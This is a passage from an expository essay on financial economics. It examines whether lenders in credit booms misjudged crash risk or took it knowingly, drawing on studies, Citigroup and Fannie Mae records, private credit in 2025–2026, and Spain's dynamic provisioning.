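An American banking law comes closer to the ideal experiment. During the National Banking Era, in the second half of the nineteenth century, opening a national bank in a town with more than 6,000 inhabitants required twice as much equity as in a smaller town. Towns of 5,900 and 6,100 people were otherwise much alike, but new banks faced a considerably higher barrier to entry in the larger one.

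Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used this difference to study competition. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. Because the law raised the cost of entry at an arbitrary population threshold, these results don't depend on the assumption, needed in the mortgage study, that new lenders chose their markets for reasons unrelated to the local economy.

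The law also made new banks above the threshold start with more equity, which alone would have made them safer. The best comparison is therefore between banks that had already opened, which faced different threats of entry but hadn't had to meet different requirements.

These banks also had no federal deposit insurance and no central bank. Competition still increased their risk, so the effect doesn't depend on modern government guarantees. This counts against theories that explain such risk-taking entirely by expected rescues. It fits the argument that protected profits give owners a reason to be careful, which competition removes.

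A small town in the 1880s differs in important ways from a national mortgage market. For example, adding a second bank to a town that had only one is a much bigger change than adding a fiftieth lender to a city. Carlson and colleagues also find that the extra credit had benefits, so their results don't imply that the government should have made entry harder everywhere.

Evidence from Spain gives some support to the same conclusion. Bedayo and colleagues find that when markets were calm, banks approved loans to firms with little equity 4.2 per cent faster in areas with strong competition. The effect was the opposite where competition was weak. However, no threshold like the American one determined how many banks each Spanish town had, so the difference may have other causes.

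None of these studies can show whether new rivals changed what established lenders believed. The denial rate falls whether a lender matches a competitor's easy terms while expecting to regret it or takes the competitor's confidence as evidence that the loans are safe.

### Selling the loans

Securitisation offers another explanation for loose lending. A lender bundles many loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. If the borrowers default, the investors bear most of the loss, so the lender has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay.

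Suppose the example bank sells 90% of its loans. The bank would then lose 2 instead of 20 in the shock, and would need a disaster premium of only 0.08 instead of 0.8. Its managers could judge the odds perfectly and still lend on very easy terms. But the buyers would now face an average loss of 0.72 a year, and they would pay less for the loans if they saw the danger. Securitisation therefore explains cheap lending only if the buyers misjudge the risk, can't see how bad the loans are, or expect somebody else to cover their losses.

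American lenders loosened their standards more where they sold more of their loans. The effect was about twice as strong from 2004, when subprime securitisation grew dramatically (see the table above). Keys and others, cited by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, found that loans that were easier to securitise defaulted more often. Bedayo and colleagues describe a study by Choi and Kim, which found that when the private market for securitised mortgages later collapsed, lenders started to spend much longer on applications for loans too large to sell to government-backed buyers. The time they spent on smaller loans, which they could still sell to those buyers, changed less.

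Choi and Kim's result is the most persuasive of these, because the collapse changed lenders' ability to sell one kind of loan much more than another. The link between loan sales and denial rates is harder to interpret because a lender with loose standards has more reason to sell its loans, so causation could run in either direction.

Securitisation and competition are also hard to separate. A mortgage company without depositors needs somebody to buy its loans, so strong demand for them may have drawn in some of the new lenders. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues find that the number of lenders still mattered after they accounted for loan sales. But if securitisation caused some of the entry, their estimates of competition's effect would include part of the effect of securitisation.

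Securitisation probably made the American mortgage boom worse, but standards have also fallen without it. Spanish banks kept their business loans, yet they approved them faster in the boom, and the banks that approved them fastest were more likely to get into trouble. Spanish banks did securitise mortgages, which may have given them more money to lend to firms, but they still bore the losses when those firms defaulted. The nineteenth-century American banks had no securitisation market.

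### Spanish evidence of knowing risk

It is harder to establish whether lenders knew what risks they were taking. In a draft from January 2005, Jiménez and Saurina concluded that their results confirmed the predictions of theories based on disaster myopia, herding, fading institutional memory, and conflicts between managers and shareholders. The abstract of the published version drops this claim. All four theories predict that banks will make worse loans in a boom, so the results can't show which is right.

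Bedayo and colleagues argue that moral hazard explains much of why banks approved loans faster in booms, because they sped up most where someone had an incentive to be careless with other people's money. When markets were calm, banks approved loans to firms with little equity about 3.8 per cent faster on average. The table shows where the effect was larger, with one explanation based on moral hazard and another based on mistaken beliefs.

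| Where banks sped up more | Fall in approval time | If they knew the risk | If they misjudged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with little equity | 4.6% | Their owners had less to lose | They held little equity because they thought lending was safe |
| Banks without listed shares | 5.5% | Shareholders couldn't watch the managers as closely | Managers heard less outside criticism |
| Industries in which the bank didn't specialise | 6.1% | Head office couldn't easily check its loan officers | The officers knew less about the industry |
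| Mediterranean coast, away from the bank's main market | 6.3% | Local officers gained from lending at head office's expense | The officers expected the property boom there to last |

In most of these cases, the explanation in the last column is at least as plausible as the one in the column before it. The coast is the best example, because it had both distant loan officers and a property bubble, and people in a bubble tend to be too optimistic. Strong local competition raised the effect there to 7.2 per cent, which is consistent with both pressure from rivals and optimism spreading among lenders.

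Bedayo and colleagues do have some evidence against the idea that bankers simply assumed recent good results would continue. If bankers had, a bank's own profits and bad loans should help to explain its haste, but taking these into account hardly changed the results. However, optimism could also come from house prices or other banks' success.

Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion from American mortgage data. Wei and Zhao, in a study that Bedayo and colleagues discuss, found that faster processing of securitised mortgages was associated with more defaults between 2004 and 2006. They attributed this to lenders expecting recent trends to continue. The two studies concern different loans in different countries, so both could be right, but the same pattern of fast approval followed by default can support either explanation.

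### What bank shareholders lost

Share prices are evidence of what investors believed, because they show how much people paid to bear a risk. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied bank shares in 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012. They measured a credit boom by how much bank lending grew relative to the economy over three years.

Large credit booms made a crash in bank shares more likely. Investors who saw this risk should have demanded a higher average return for holding the shares, but average returns were lower. Baron and Xiong's estimates imply that bank shares underperformed safe assets by 37.3 percentage points over the three years after the largest 5 per cent of credit expansions.

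An example shows why this is evidence about beliefs. Suppose a bank share will be worth 110 next year if there is no crash and nothing if there is one, and the chance of a crash is 4 per cent. Investors want an average return of 6 per cent. If they know the odds, they will pay 99.6. If they ignore the risk of a crash, they will pay 103.8, and their average return will be only 1.8 per cent, which may be less than the return on a government bond.

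Now suppose investors know the odds but expect the government to protect the bank's creditors. The bank can borrow more cheaply, so its share will be worth 115 if there is no crash. Investors will pay 104.2 for it, nearly the same price as those who ignored the danger. But their average return is still 6 per cent, because the price reflects the risk of a crash. An expected rescue can therefore explain why bank shares are expensive in a boom, but not why buyers do so badly afterwards.

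Greater willingness to take risk can't fully explain the losses either. It may lead investors to accept a smaller reward for holding bank shares, but it gives them no reason to accept a lower average return than a safe asset offers, with the chance of a crash as well. The simplest explanation is that they underestimated the risk of a crash.

This is the strongest evidence in the section for disaster myopia, but it concerns only shareholders. It counts against the theory that bank owners knowingly gambled at the public's expense. Managers may still have recognized the danger and kept lending at shareholders' expense because their bonuses depended on it, while shareholders failed to notice. Creditors may also have expected a rescue even as shareholders overlooked the risk of a crash.

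As with counts of bank failures, the number of independent cases is smaller than the total, because the crises of the 1930s and 2008 struck many countries at once. Some of the low returns may reflect bad luck in those episodes. But Bedayo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz that found a similar pattern among individual banks. Those that had grown their lending quickly later had lower share returns, lower profits and more defaults.

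### Looking for disaster myopia by name

Few researchers have tried to test disaster myopia itself. One attempt is *The 2007–2008 Financial Crisis: Is There Evidence of Disaster Myopia?* (2012), by Céline Gimet and Camille Cornand, who later worked on the French experiment on disaster estimates. Tests on market or banking data have to be indirect, because lenders who saw the danger but expected a rescue or a bonus might have behaved the same way as lenders who didn't see it.

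A bank's own loss forecasts are more direct evidence of what it believed. Bhojraj and colleagues (October 2025) studied overreaction in forecasts that banks keep confidential. Such forecasts are less likely to be written to impress investors, although a bank may still skew them if supervisors will use them to set capital requirements. They usually give an expected loss so, like the survey forecasts of credit spreads, they don't directly show how likely the bank thought a disaster was.

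Researchers can also test whether a painful experience makes a bank more careful. In 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed, causing heavy losses at some banks. If fading memory is the main cause of loose lending, the banks that suffered most in 1998 should have remembered that crisis best and been better prepared for the next one.

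Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012), in *This Time Is the Same*, found that American banks whose shares had done badly in 1998 also tended to do badly in the crisis that began in 2007, and were more likely to fail. These banks seem to have kept some trait through both crises, such as how they funded themselves or how much risk they were used to taking. A bank that kept the same business after severe losses in 1998 may have judged that the profits were worth the losses, or its managers may have decided that 1998 was a freak event.

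The result counts against the simplest version of disaster myopia, in which a bad shock reliably makes the banks it hits more cautious. It is less of a problem for Guttentag and Herring's version, because they expected only a major shock to change bankers' minds, and most of these banks survived 1998 and soon returned to profit. Many of the people involved could also have left in the nine years that followed. But the same nine years had passed for all American banks, so the passage of time can't explain why some were so much more exposed than others in 2007.

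## Case records: sovereign loans before 1982, Citigroup before 2007 and private credit today

Bank documents, sworn testimony and managers' personal purchases give a closer view of what people at particular banks believed. Some of these records also show what happened to lenders that tried to stay out of a boom.

### Lending to Mexico and Brazil

In August 1982 Mexico told its creditors that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debts, and much of Latin America was soon in the same position. Guttentag and Herring report that at the end of that year nine large American banks had claims on Brazil equal to 48.8 per cent of their capital, or about $14 billion, and claims on Mexico equal to 45.2 per cent, or about $13 billion. If both countries had repaid only half, the banks would have lost 47 per cent of their capital. This measure of capital was generous, because it counted some long-term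 debt and loan-loss provisions as well as equity. Eight of the ten largest banks disclosed loans to five troubled countries that exceeded their equity, and at three of them the loans were more than twice their equity.

At the time, American law limited a national bank's lending to any one borrower to 10 per cent of the bank's capital. But regulators counted each company or agency in a foreign country as a separate borrower if it could repay from its own income. A bank could therefore lend the maximum to each of ten Mexican companies and have its entire capital at risk in Mexico. All ten would need dollars to repay, so if Mexico ran out of dollars, they would stop paying together, however well each was run. Guttentag and Herring call this a transfer shock.

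Recent results gave bankers little reason to worry about foreign loans. Citibank lost an average of 0.29 per cent a year on them between 1971 and 1980, compared with 0.70 per cent on its domestic loans. But if a wave of foreign defaults came once in 40 years and cost more than about 16 per cent of foreign loans, it would wipe out that advantage. Ten calm years are also weak evidence that no such wave is coming.

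In the previous wave of foreign lending, in the 1920s, American investors bought about 800 issues of foreign bonds, and no major default occurred before 1930. By 1937, 84 per cent of the bonds were at least partly in default. Four decades later, most of the bankers who remembered this had left the industry.

Loan prices give some indication of how risky lenders thought these loans were. Guttentag and Herring cite a 1984 study by Sebastian Edwards, who used interest-rate spreads to estimate how likely lenders thought default was in five Latin American countries between 1976 and 1980. The estimate rose significantly only for Venezuela. It rose slightly for Brazil and fell for Argentina, Uruguay and Mexico, although the true danger was probably growing.

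However, competition can also lower spreads. An average of 66 financial institutions a year entered the international loan market between 1973 and 1980. In a survey by the Group of Thirty, an association of senior bankers and officials, 70 per cent of banks said that aggressive pricing by new entrants was a very important source of pressure on spreads. A bank that saw the danger in Mexico would have had to accept the lower spread or lose the loan. But competition alone would have tended to narrow spreads for every country, so the differences between countries probably reflect lenders' opinions to some extent.

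In early 1982, a large Japanese bank gave Guttentag and Herring unusually direct evidence of the difference between where it was willing to lend and where it actually lent. Its five largest country quotas, or limits on lending, were for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. Its five largest actual exposures were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada. The bank evidently preferred to lend to rich, stable countries, but it could lend only where people wanted to borrow. It may have judged the relative risks quite well and still lent most of its money to riskier countries than it preferred.

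Other evidence points more clearly to misjudgement. Banks routinely lent without adequate figures for what a country already owed, and they gave little weight to the chance that several large borrowers would get into trouble together. Warnings were available by May 1980, when Guttentag and Herring wrote that the probability of a shock seemed to have risen. In June 1981 they debated Jack Guenther of Citibank, who argued that a global debt crisis was not looming. Guenther was also the source of Citibank's reassuring loss figures. A banker defending his own loans in public may sound more confident than he is, but the figures would have reassured his colleagues too.

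Lending continued until just before the crisis, much of it through short-term loans. Some of the money financed capital flight, as residents of the borrowing countries lost confidence in their governments and moved their savings abroad. International banks received some of these savings as deposits, so they could have seen the flight in their own accounts. Guttentag and Herring attribute the banks' slow reaction to cognitive dissonance, but banks also had a sound reason to keep lending. If a bank has lent a country 45 and lending 5 more will keep it paying, the new loan may look cheaper than a default, even to a manager who expects trouble.

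A written record of a disaster doesn't guarantee restraint either. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England defaulted and ruined the three greatest banks in Florence. The Medici knew the danger and prohibited loans to sovereigns in their branches' founding agreements. But they made exceptions, because a king could bring a bank much other business, and they lent heavily to Edward IV. Defaults by their royal borrowers contributed to the bank's decline.

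### Citigroup's loans for buyouts

In July 2007, Citigroup's Charles Prince said of the leveraged loans that private equity firms were using to buy companies that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He had just said that things would be complicated when the music stopped, so he clearly expected the boom to end. His remark is probably the most quoted evidence that bankers saw the risks before 2007, though people often take it to be about mortgages.

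Terms on these loans had become very easy, according to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. Interest rates fell as the deals got larger. Some loans let the borrower pay interest by taking on more debt, and others, known as covenant-lite, dropped the usual promises to limit other borrowing and keep a minimum amount of cash.

Prince told the commission that private equity firms were driving hard bargains and that no single bank could credibly withdraw, so he had suggested that regulators tighten standards for all banks. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, gives a similar account in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010). He recalls Prince asking at a June 2007 dinner, about two weeks before the remark, whether regulators could order banks to stop taking such risks.

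At a public hearing on 8 April 2010, Prince attributed the pressure to the risk of losing staff. Foley (2010), in *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*, reports that he compared a securities firm to a baseball team whose players have no contracts and can join another team at any time. Prince argued that a bank that told its bankers to sit out a market for a year would have nobody left to run the business. The commission's vice-chairman, Bill Thomas, compared him to a lemming, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010).

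If Prince was right about staff, a cautious bank loses employees as well as loans. The example bank that keeps charging its full disaster premium loses 60 per cent of its borrowers, but it can hope to win them back after a crash. If its lending team has left by then, it may be unable to return to the market even when loans are priced sensibly again.

Prince's testimony deserves some suspicion, because an executive who has presided over heavy losses has an obvious reason to blame competition. Paulson's account makes it more credible, since he had no need to defend Citigroup, although he also wrote after the crash. Evidence from 2007 is less favourable to Prince. In minutes of a meeting that year, published in part by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, bank supervisors recorded that Citigroup's senior management, business lines and risk managers "did not fully appreciate" the market risk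 of the leveraged loans in its pipeline.

Both accounts can be true. Citigroup planned to sell most of these loans to other investors, so its main risk was that buyers would disappear after it had promised the money. That happened in the summer of 2007, and the banks were left holding the loans. Prince seems to have known that the terms were bad and the boom would end, but not how much his bank could lose when it did.

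### The mortgage securities that Citigroup thought were safe

Citigroup's mortgage losses came largely from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools bonds, here mostly backed by subprime mortgages, and divides their payments into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche bears the first losses, and the top one, known as super-senior, loses money only after all the tranches below it have been wiped out. Citigroup kept $43 billion of supposedly high-quality tranches. Foley reports that its board did not discuss them until September 2007 and that the bank eventually wrote off $30 billion.

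Prince had described the buyout loans as a risk that Citigroup could not refuse, but he gave a different explanation for the losses on mortgage securities. According to HuffPost, he said that neither his chief risk officer nor any senior banker or trader saw "any material risk of loss" in them until October 2007. He told the commission that $40 billion of top-rated securities would not normally worry a company with a $2 trillion balance sheet, and that he found it hard to fault the traders who kept them.

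The $40 billion was only 2 per cent of Citigroup's assets, but a $30 billion write-off equals 1.5 per cent of assets. A loss of that size would take almost a fifth of the equity of a bank whose equity is 8 per cent of its assets.

The business also looked small to the people who ran it. Maheras (2010), a former joint head of Citigroup's investment bank, testified that CDOs brought in less than 2 per cent of its $27 billion of revenue in 2006, their best year. That is about $540 million at most, so the write-off equalled some 55 years of CDO revenue at the 2006 rate. Managers who use revenue to decide what to watch will easily miss a low-revenue business that can lose a great deal.

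Citigroup was also slow to add up its exposure. On 15 October 2007 it publicly reported $13 billion of subprime exposure, but it gave its board a figure of $55 billion in the same quarter, according to a letter from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). The larger figure included $16 billion of super-senior debt that it held directly and $27 billion that its promises to investors could oblige it to take on. Guttentag and Herring treat missing information of this kind as a symptom of disaster myopia. The gap may instead have arisen because managers didn't count super-senior tranches as subprime, which would also suggest that they thought the tranches were safe.

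Barnes (2010), a former Citigroup risk manager, testified that the bank valued its super-senior tranches by looking at the returns on similar top-rated tranches that had recently been sold. If all the buyers ignored the chance of a national fall in house prices, Citigroup's valuations would ignore it too. He also said that risk managers discussed the severity of the bank's stress tests with the business but had the final say.

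Several facts count against the idea that Citigroup's leaders knowingly gambled with other people's money. Prince said that he had kept virtually every share he acquired in nearly 30 years and watched the price fall from $50 to less than $1. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he also said that when he became chief executive in 2003, he took the risk managers out of the business units and had the chief risk officer report directly to him. The risk managers' pay did not depend on the units' profits or volumes, which removed one of the usual incentives to overlook risk, but they still missed it.

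Like Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept the tranches, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that all three "had believed their own models". The insurer AIG, which had been covering losses on such tranches, began to withdraw as house prices peaked. This gave the banks a chance to reconsider, but securities firms instead kept more of the risk themselves. Gary Gorton, the economist who had designed AIG's model, told the commission that this seemed "kind of odd", given what AIG had concluded.

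### What the loan checkers saw

Employees below the top executives at Citigroup and other banks could see that the mortgages were getting worse. Richard Bowen, who supervised the underwriters checking mortgages that Citigroup bought, testified that a chief risk officer in its consumer lending business had changed many of the underwriters' rejections to approvals. Bowen said he warned senior executives in 2006 about declining standards.

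Banks also hired outside firms to check samples of the mortgages they were about to buy. One of them, Clayton Holdings, recorded how many loans failed the lenders' stated guidelines and how many of those the banks accepted anyway. The table shows some of the figures that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published for January 2006 to June 2007.

| Bank | Loans that failed the check | Failed loans accepted anyway | Accepted failures as a share of all loans checked |
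|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% | 13% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% | 17% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Lehman Brothers | 26% | 37% | 10% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| All banks in the sample | 28% | 39% | 11% |

Clayton's president, Keith Johnson, thought banks often accepted the loans to preserve their relationship with the mortgage company, which might otherwise sell to a competitor. He also offered Clayton's results to the rating agencies. By his account, the agencies thought the data were great but didn't want them because giving lower ratings would lose the agencies business.

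These figures need careful reading, because a bank that adds its own strict conditions will reject more loans at first and may then reasonably accept some of them after a closer look. Clayton's vice-president Vicki Beal testified that banks had been adding such conditions while mortgage companies loosened theirs. But the banks also bought many mortgages that nobody had sampled, some of which must have had the same faults.

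The Citigroup evidence also makes it hard to attribute a single belief to the bank. An underwriter could know that many files lacked documents while a trader several levels away thought the super-senior tranche would survive any plausible number of defaults. In a 2007 memo that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also quoted, a government examiner worried that committees might get so used to seeing risky products that they would miss gradual changes, as had happened with property in the 1980s. The examiner suggested occasionally sending the most extreme deals to the chief risk officer, who would see them with fresher eyes.

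### What bankers expected house prices to do

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reproduces an August 2005 report in which Lehman Brothers' mortgage analysts estimated losses on a pool of subprime mortgages under five paths for house prices and assigned a probability to each path.

| House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
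| Rise 8% a year throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 6.0 per cent. The analysts understood that falling prices would be disastrous for subprime mortgages, and called the last scenario a "meltdown", but they thought it unlikely. If they had given it a 25 per cent chance, taking the extra 20 points from the middle scenario, the expected loss would have been 8.3 per cent. They also underestimated how bad a meltdown could be. Their worst case amounted to a fall of 14 per cent over three years, but American house prices eventually fell by more than a quarter.

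This is some of the best evidence for mistaken beliefs in any of the booms, because it separates the probability of a crash from its consequences. It still doesn't prove disaster myopia. House prices had not had a sustained national fall since the 1930s, so a careful forecaster might also have arrived at 5 per cent. Lehman also sold mortgage securities, so its analysts had a reason to reassure clients.

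That objection applies less to private purchases. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied how 400 middle managers in securitisation bought and sold their own homes. If these managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold houses or at least avoided buying more. They were no more likely to do either than stock analysts or lawyers with no connection to property. Some groups of them bought especially aggressively.

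People buy homes to live in as well as for profit, and a manager with a large bonus may buy a bigger one whatever the outlook for prices. The result also concerns house prices more than loan quality. A manager could know that borrowers were lying about their incomes and still expect rising prices to protect everyone from losses. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that Wall Street in general saw the crash coming and sold the risk to ignorant investors.

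Senior executives at Lehman had less excuse than its analysts. In 2006 they decided to hold more long-term investments instead of selling them on. They kept expanding in property as the market weakened, and regularly disregarded the firm's own risk limits and its risk managers' warnings. They believed that growing while others retreated would work, as it had in earlier downturns, so their memory of past crises was part of the problem.

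### Models fitted to a calm decade

In a February 2009 speech, *Why banks failed the stress test*, the Bank of England's head of financial stability called the years from 1998 to 2007 a "Golden Decade" (Haldane, 2009). Bank share prices rose by almost 60 per cent in that period, and bank balance sheets more than tripled. He argued that many risk models relied on detailed data from those years, so they treated an unusually calm period as normal.

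Over the long run, British economic growth had been four times as variable as during the Golden Decade, unemployment five times and inflation seven times. The choice of period mattered even when British banks simulated, as the rules required, a recession of a kind that comes once in 25 years. Such a recession meant a fall in output of 1.4 per cent based on the 25 years before 2007, but 3.8 per cent based on the full historical record.

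The short sample caused the largest pricing errors for rare losses. Haldane imagined a firm that in 2007 sold insurance against falls in British share prices, with premiums based on data from the Golden Decade. If the long-run record was the better guide, the firm would have undercharged by about 45 per cent for insurance against any fall from the current level, and by nearly 90 per cent for insurance that paid out only if share prices halved.

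Someone who used these models could sincerely believe the risk was small, but banks chose which data to use and how severe to make their stress tests. Haldane recalled a seminar before the crisis at which officials asked banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker said that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests and show the results to management. If a severe shock came, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank.

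The story comes from one official's memory of one meeting, but it describes a plausible way for pay and expected rescues to produce mistaken beliefs. Staff who avoid the severe test never learn its result, so their managers see only mild results and may honestly conclude that the bank is safe. Haldane also criticised the authorities, whose own stress tests relied too heavily on the calm years.

### What it cost to hold back

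Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, left a written record of the choice a cautious firm faces. In June 2005 its head of single-family lending, Thomas Lund, told senior colleagues that risk had "accelerated dramatically", citing riskier mortgages, borrowers with more debt and growing concern about a housing bubble. He said Fannie could "stay the course" or "meet the market where the market is".

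According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Lund expected that keeping Fannie's existing standards would protect its capital and the quality of its loans, but would reduce its revenue, earnings and market share and weaken its relationships with customers. Fannie was already losing business. Countrywide, its largest supplier of mortgages, had loosened its standards and was selling Fannie a falling share of its loans, because Fannie wouldn't buy those that met only the looser standards.

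The following month, Citibank executives told Fannie's board that staying the course was not an option. Citibank had an interest in Fannie's decision because it was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie. Over the next two years, its sales to Fannie grew by more than a quarter, and its sales of interest-only mortgages more than tripled.

Fannie's board decided to stay the course for the time being while preparing to compete in riskier mortgages, but the company was already buying more of them by September 2005. The government took it over three years later. Fannie is the clearest example here of competition eroding standards at a firm that saw the danger, because Lund described both the danger and the pressure before the crash. Competition was not the only influence, since investors believed the government stood behind Fannie, which made buying riskier mortgages cheaper to finance.

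Andrew Beal, a Texan banker, held out for longer. *The Banker Who Said No* (2009), a Forbes article by Bernard Condon and Nathan Vardi, reports that from 2004 Beal Bank all but stopped making and buying loans because Beal thought lenders were charging too little for the risk. He halved his staff and let the bank shrink. Regulators and rating agencies were puzzled, and one of his directors asked whether the bank had become a dinosaur. After the crash he bought loans cheaply from lenders that needed money and tripled the bank's assets to $7 billion in 15 months.

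Beal owned almost all of his bank, so outside shareholders could not replace him for earning less than rivals, and he could expect to receive most of the reward for waiting. Few managers of large public banks are in that position. He was also proved right within about four years. If the boom had lasted until 2014, he would have given up ten years of profits, and his caution would have looked much more like a mistake.

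### Private credit and leveraged loans in 2025 and 2026

Much of the lending that worried Prince has since moved outside banks. In private credit, investment funds lend directly to companies, and the loans usually have no public market. The funds compete with banks and with the market for leveraged loans, where covenant-lite terms, still fairly new in 2007, have become standard. In April 2025 the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* estimated that, at the end of 2024, about 40 per cent of companies borrowing from private credit funds were spending more cash than they brought in, up from 25 per cent in 2021.

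Two American companies, Tricolor and First Brands, failed in September 2025, raising doubts about how carefully lenders were checking borrowers. Tricolor sold used cars and lent customers the money to buy them, often to people with no credit history. First Brands made car parts and had borrowed heavily, partly against its customers' unpaid invoices. Both faced allegations that they had pledged the same assets to more than one lender. JPMorgan lost $170 million on Tricolor, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared such failures to cockroaches, warning that seeing one meant there were likely to be more.

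Neither case is a clean test of private credit. Banks provided much of Tricolor's funding, and many of First Brands' loans were ordinary, tradable leveraged loans. Fraud also happens in normal times. But checking whether a borrower has already pledged its collateral is a basic part of lending, and several experienced lenders to the same companies seem to have missed the problem. Models in which competition makes careful checks less worthwhile predict such failures, as does the simpler explanation that lenders had stopped expecting trouble.

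Dimon's position resembles Prince's. In May 2024 he said there could be "hell to pay" if private credit went wrong. In February 2025 JPMorgan set aside another $50 billion for direct lending to companies. Dimon may believe that his bank chooses its borrowers better than others do, and he may be right. But given his warnings, disaster myopia would be a poor explanation if those loans went bad.

Banks are still exposed to losses on loans that have moved to private credit funds, because they lend to the funds. In October 2025 the IMF put American and European banks' exposure to non-bank financial firms, including private credit funds, at about $4.5 trillion. A fund's investors bear the first losses on its loans, which partly protects the banks, but a bank may not know how many of the funds it lends to have lent to the same companies. In August 2026 the FDIC reported that American banks' lending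 was growing quickly while their losses remained low, so there was little sign of danger in the banks' own figures.

In December 2025 the Bank of England began studying how private markets would cope with a severe global recession. It asked banks and investment funds to work out how they would respond. Their answers should reveal plans that make sense for one firm but fail if every firm follows them, such as selling the same loans at once. The answers will be useful only if the firms are more willing to imagine a severe shock than the bankers at Haldane's seminar were.

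## Rules meant to restrain lenders in good times, and what they achieved

Before 2008, most officials didn't notice the dangerous boom any sooner than lenders did, even though bank supervisors see the accounts of every bank they oversee and earn no bonuses from its loans. In March 2007, Treasury Secretary Paulson told a congressional subcommittee that the trouble in subprime mortgages "appears to be contained". Early in 2008, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told senators that some small banks might fail but that he did not anticipate such problems at the large international ones. Both remarks appear in *Appearance before the Parliamentary Inquiry Committee on the Financial Crisis* by the AEB, a Spanish banking association that had an interest in showing that the crisis surprised officials as well as bankers.

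Official forecasts for Spain were no better. In 2008 the country's central bank, Banco de España, forecast economic growth of 2.1 per cent for 2009, according to its later report on the crisis. The International Monetary Fund, the European Commission and the OECD forecast growth of between 1.1 and 1.8 per cent, but the economy shrank by 3.6 per cent.

### Why supervisors act late

Guttentag and Herring argued in 1986 that supervisors are likely to share banks' disaster myopia when optimism prevails. Supervisors mostly assess a bank's present condition, which looks excellent late in a boom. In the 1980s they also doubted they had the legal authority or competence to limit how much a bank could lend to one country. American supervisors instead made banks add up their foreign exposures and report the largest to their directors, but only after those exposures had become very large. The agency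 that oversaw savings and loan associations did not start doing the same for interest-rate risk until 1984, although rising rates had brought the industry close to insolvency by 1981.

Capital rules also came late. Regulators began to require extra capital against loans to foreign countries only after the 1982 debt crisis, when lenders were frightened and no longer needed restraining. The requirements applied mostly to loans to countries that were already in trouble.

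Supervisors have the least influence when banks are most profitable. Herring adds that their influence rises sharply in a crisis, when they press banks to build up protection against future losses. This is the worst time to do it, because the easiest way for a bank short of capital to comply is to lend less. He therefore favours a published rule that works automatically, so that supervisors don't have to bargain with a profitable bank over whether it should be careful that year.

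### Spain's automatic reserves

Banco de España introduced such a rule in July 2000. Spain had recently adopted the euro, and interest rates that suited the euro area as a whole were too low for a country where credit was growing by more than 15 per cent a year. According to *Dynamic Provisioning* (Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero, 2013), the authorities wanted to slow lending and to protect banks from the losses that would follow the boom. Both authors worked for BBVA, a large Spanish bank.

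Banks already made specific provisions, which cover loans that have visibly gone bad. These are low in a boom and jump in a recession. The new rule, called dynamic provisioning, added a general provision that moves in the opposite direction. Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, give the formula used from 2005, which in simple form is:

general provision = α × growth in loans + β × total loans − specific provisions

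Here β is the average yearly rate of specific provisions over the last credit cycle, and α is an extra charge on new lending. Banco de España set both for six classes of loan. For loans to small firms, α was 1.8 per cent and β was 0.65 per cent.

Suppose a bank ends a good year with 100 million of these loans, 10 million more than a year earlier, and makes specific provisions of 0.1 million. It has to put 0.18 + 0.65 − 0.1, or 0.73 million, into its general reserve. In a bad year its lending doesn't grow and its specific provisions rise to 1.5 million, so it takes 1.5 − 0.65, or 0.85 million, out of the reserve. Its total charge against profit is 0.83 million in the good year and, as long as the reserve lasts, 0.65 million in the bad one.

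The rule therefore works whichever explanation of loose lending is right. Bankers have to provide for average losses even if they believe defaults won't return. Those who do expect defaults can provide for them without falling behind domestic rivals, because the rule applies to those rivals too.

### What the reserves did for borrowers

Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) tested the rule with Spanish loan records covering more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks. Because the charge depended on the kinds of loans a bank held, some banks had to reserve much more than others. Many firms borrowed from several banks, so the researchers could compare how much credit the same firm got at the same time from banks with different requirements. This largely rules out the possibility that lending differed only because the banks with larger reserves had healthier customers.

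When the rule began in 2000, banks that had to set aside larger provisions cut their lending to a given firm by more than other banks did. But firms borrowed elsewhere, and after three quarters their total credit had not discernibly fallen. The provisions also had no effect on firms' assets, employment or survival in good times.

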